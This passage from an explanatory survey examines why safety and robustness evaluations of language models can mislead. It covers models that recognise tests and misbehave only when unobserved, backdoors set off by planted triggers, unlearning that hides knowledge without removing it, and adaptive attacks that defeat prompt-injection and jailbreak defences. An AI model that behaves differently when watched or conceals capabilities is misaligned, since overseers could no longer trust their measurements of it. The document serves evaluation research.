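while the rate that matters to users is u, assuming the model doesn't mistake real use for a test. Take a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so that r is 0. If it recognises 20% of scenarios and misbehaves in a quarter of the others, it scores 20%. Training then brings the score down to 5%. This could mean that u fell from 25% to about 6%. It could equally mean that u stayed where it was and the model now recognises 80% of the scenarios, in which case users are no safer than before.

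Something like this happened with Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models trained on honeypots. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, then rose to roughly 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its internal activations a direction associated with recognising tests. The true rate could be higher, because the correction was only partial, or lower, because changing a model's activations may disturb more than its recognition of tests. An experiment by Hua and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), gives the technique some independent support. They deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, and a similar adjustment made it behave in a test as it did with real users.

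Honeypot training may have helped Sonnet 4.5 learn to recognise tests, but models can acquire the ability without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic hadn't trained on the honeypots, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took the situation for a test but didn't say so.

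Because of such silent cases, counting how often a model mentions a test will underestimate how often it recognises one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the underestimate may grow.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the model doesn't always behave better. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference is partly due to what a model thinks the test is measuring. For instance,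 a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get past it. In the formula, r was higher than u, so the test made these models look worse than they were.

Test scores can still help to rank models, since models that did better on the test in the same study also tended to do better in real use. But the scores can't provide a reliable rate of misbehaviour, and sometimes evaluators won't rely on them at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

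Anthropic's latest automated misalignment scores need the same caution. Lower is better, and the scores fall steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). When Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed the scores in December 2026, he warned that models' rising recognition of tests complicates the trend. Larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, so the decline could come from that or from better behaviour.

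### Planted triggers

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a planted trigger appeared. They found that adversarial training could make the models better at recognising the trigger instead of removing the misbehaviour.

Later researchers have made progress in finding such behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of one of these models, which repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest among its suspected triggers. None of those phrases set off the behaviour, so an auditor who tried them and looked only at the replies would have found nothing wrong.

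Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, a method that helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also applied it to *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested lowered the model's score on questions about cyberattacks but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some did so through mechanisms resembling a planted trigger.

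## How can one tell whether a model learned the task or the generator?

A model that has forgotten dangerous knowledge and one that only hides it can earn the same test score. All adversarial training has this ambiguity, and no single test resolves it. A developer can narrow it down with six checks:

1. Change features of the attack that shouldn't affect the answer, such as its position or wording, as Jia and Liang did with AddSentMod. If the score drops, the model relied on those features. If it holds, the model may still rely on a feature that nobody thought to change.
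2. Use a generator that played no part in training. A drop shows that the training didn't carry over, but not whether the cause is an artifact or a blind spot. A steady score may only mean that the two generators are alike.
3. Optimise a fresh attacker against the finished model and state its budget: how many attempts it gets, how much computation it uses and what it can see of the model. One success proves that a weakness exists, as the fresh Go attacker's wins did. Failure shows only that this attacker found nothing within this budget.
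4. Test harmless inputs that share the attacks' surface features, like the harmless prompts containing "override" that Li and colleagues gave to injection defences. A model that refuses them more often than it did before training has probably learned to react to those features. A model that accepts them may still miss real attacks.
5. Test natural data. This shows what the training costs or gains in ordinary use, but says little about robustness, because ordinary data contains few attacks.
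6. Train another copy of the starting model on an equal amount of ordinary data and run the same tests on it. Otherwise the gain might come from extra training of any kind. The result depends on what "equal" means, since adversarial examples written by people cost more than ordinary ones.

### Partial-input baselines

One can detect some artifacts before training the real model by using a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained and tested on only part of each example. If the baseline still predicts the answer, that part alone reveals the answer.

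The best-known result comes from inference data, where each example pairs a premise with a statement. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the statements alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, a large dataset written by paid workers, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. To contradict a premise, the workers often added "nobody" or "no", and because many premises described dogs, they also wrote about cats. Three strong models given both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the examples this classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the rest.

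A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model given only part of each input fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise and one to each statement. The two words together determined the label, but neither was informative alone, so a model given only one sentence could do no better than chance. A model given both could get every label right from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

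Real data contains weaker versions of this. A BERT-based model that saw only the statement scored 70.1% on SNLI. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed free of artifacts. For example, given "camera" and the statement that a young boy is crying, it correctly chose contradiction, presumably because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

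Even if a partial-input baseline succeeds on a dataset, a full model trained on the same data may not rely on the same shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input or word-counting classifier answered correctly. They kept the revealing sentence and edited its context so that the right answer changed. A RoBERTa model trained on the full inputs of the flawed data got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from "left open" to "implied". The full model was therefore using the context most of the time, though it had also learned some of the shortcuts.

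The statement-only RoBERTa nearly matched the full one on Adversarial NLI, but that likewise doesn't prove that the full model relied only on cues in the statements.

### Contrast sets

Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples resemble a *contrast set*, a group of slightly altered copies of a test example, usually with different right answers. An adversarial example is nearly the reverse, since it changes the input but keeps the right answer. The difference matters because adversarial training rewards a model for keeping its answer when the input changes, and the model can learn to do so even when the right answer has changed.

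In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, edit examples from ten language datasets to make contrast sets. On DROP, which asks for arithmetic and comparisons over a paragraph, they might change "shortest" to "longest" or swap the dates of two events. A leading model's F1 score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it answered every version of a question correctly in only 39% of the sets. A grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark was right on both versions of a sentence 17.3% of the time.

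The edited examples weren't much harder for people. On the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested themselves, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower than on the originals. The models are from 2020, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores, but the method doesn't depend on the model. The researchers kept models out of the editing so that no one model's quirks would shape the test. They also concede that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one exposes a wrong rule, but a model that passes could still fail on edits that nobody made.

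### Why adaptive attacks became the standard

An *adaptive attack* is one designed to defeat a particular defence. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. Machine learning researchers adopted the same assumption after many defences that had looked strong turned out not to be.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) was the turning point for images. It re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design produces, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly,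 and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that an attack is too weak to be informative: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks that can't see the gradient beat attacks that can, or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was robust, though the list was never meant for that. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still score well because of gradient masking.

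Language-model researchers then repeated much of this history. Many tested defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences against prompt injection in 2025, each more than half the time. Late that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success was originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

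Three of the twelve defences were trained on simulated attacks. Attacks on one of them, Meta-SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark but 96% of the time when tailored to the defence. Tailored attacks on the other two, StruQ and a jailbreak defence called Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the failure of early image defences that trained on stored or weak attacks. They warn against ranking the twelve by these figures because they chose both the benchmark and the attack to suit each defence.

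People were still better attackers than programs in 2025. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of scenarios, where an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time.

### Newer results and the attacker's budget

Re-evaluations from 2026 mostly agree. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small Qwen model. Counting only the most successful attack of each type on each defence, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 chosen for being vulnerable. The team's own defence, which trains on deliberately varied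 attacks and checks each action against the user's request, kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. That is encouraging, but the team ran the attacks on its own defence, as the developers of the twelve broken defences had.

Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement have held up better so far. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks every action an agent attempts against fixed rules. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one attack template, and call the result a single small data point.

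An adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, ran an attack optimiser on its model, but the optimiser made no progress because it received no signal about which attempts came closer to succeeding. The paper could have reported a perfect score, but it left the runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

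Even when an attack works, its success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

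The attacker's ability matters as much as its persistence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents attack several models in 100 invented scenarios, with the defences outside the model switched off. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries, so a developer who had only those attackers would have concluded that the problem was solved. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the model resisted attack in 87% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 66% with the full budget of up to 320.

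The attack budget also includes what the attacker has already learned. When the strongest attacker started with no stored strategies, it failed to break the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash in 35% of scenarios after 150 queries each. It failed in 5% when it could carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next.

Most injection tests plant dangerous requests, so a model can pass by recognising the danger, without noticing that the request didn't come from the user. Kurakin and colleagues also removed this cue by planting instructions that were harmless but irrelevant, such as to record somebody's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a chemistry lesson.

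### Is a test built to fool one model fair to others?

Researchers often save successful attacks and reuse them to compare models. This favours models whose errors differ from those of the model originally attacked. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but share only 10 of those errors. On a test made of the old model's 100 errors, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000 questions.

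In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that examples that current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Researchers could top the leaderboard of an adversarial test set with a model that makes different mistakes from the one the examples were chosen to fool. The test might also omit skills that the earlier model had already mastered, so it would not penalize a new model that lacked them.

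In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing test sets and removed the examples that were easy for a chosen adversary model, repeating this with 18 adversaries. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI, an inference test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, and nearly every model fell several places when the adversary was built on the same pretrained model. On the two inference datasets with individual annotators' labels, stronger adversaries also left more examples on which the annotators had disagreed, so the comparison increasingly depended on debatable answers.

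There is also a case for adversarial tests. *Dynabench* argues that models reach the ceiling on ordinary benchmarks and exploit their artifacts. Bowman and Dahl accept both complaints but would rather fix ordinary tests with more examples and better labels. Phang and colleagues' results also partly favour adversarial tests, because filtering with a strong adversary made the test harder for almost all models, not just the adversary. On Bartolo and colleagues' human-written questions, stronger models still tended to do better. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating many different models and not using the adversary to judge how hard the test is.

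Bowman and Dahl also allow for adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each system. Testing every model with a fresh attacker on the same budget is roughly such a competition. Their objection therefore applies to ranking models on stored attacks, and much less to attacking each model anew.

### Three invented models

Suppose an assistant summarises documents and should ignore any instructions that outsiders have planted in them. At first it obeys half of them. A generator produces training documents with planted instructions, always in English and always starting with "Important:". Three developers each train a copy of the assistant on these documents. The *artifact* model has learned only to ignore every sentence that starts with "Important:". The *blind-spot* model resists nearly all English instructions, however they start, but still obeys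 half of those in other languages. The *general* model resists nearly all of them in any language. A fourth copy, the *control*, trains on the same number of ordinary documents.

| Errors | Control | Artifact | Blind spot | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator | 50% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Same attacks without "Important:" | 50% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| New generator, half in other languages | 50% | 50% | 27% | 6% |
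| Fresh attacker, 100 attempts per document | 99% | 99% | 99% | 40% |
| Harmless "Important:" sentences left out of the summary | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3% |
| Natural documents | 3% | 8% | 4% | 4% |

The same-generator test ranks the three trained models in exactly the wrong order. Removing "Important:" separates the artifact model from the other two, and so do the harmless sentences. The natural test also separates it, but only because 5% of ordinary documents happen to contain such a sentence.

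None of those tests reveals the blind spot. Only the tests with a new generator and a fresh attacker distinguish the blind-spot model from the general one. The fresh-attacker test doesn't distinguish the artifact model, the blind-spot model and the control from one another, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a model to succeed. Comparison with the control shows that the general model's robustness came from the adversarial data, and that training on ordinary documents instead would have made it slightly better at ordinary work.

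These results depend on the tester having thought to test other languages. If the new generator and the fresh attacker had both written only in English, the blind-spot model would have matched or beaten the general one in every row of the table.

Adding more tests doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model could pass any finite set of tests and still fail on some other input. A model with a planted trigger is a practical example. Statistics help only a little. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on a model's output let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed. A filter that failed on one attack in 5,000 would block all of 15,000 independent attacks only about 5% of the time, so this filter's failure rate is probably lower than one in 5,000. But that estimate holds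 only for random attacks from the same source, and a real attacker looks for inputs that get through.

Some image defences come with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a set. Feng and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs mostly concern small changes to pixels, because it is much harder to define the set of all the ways an attacker might reword a sentence.
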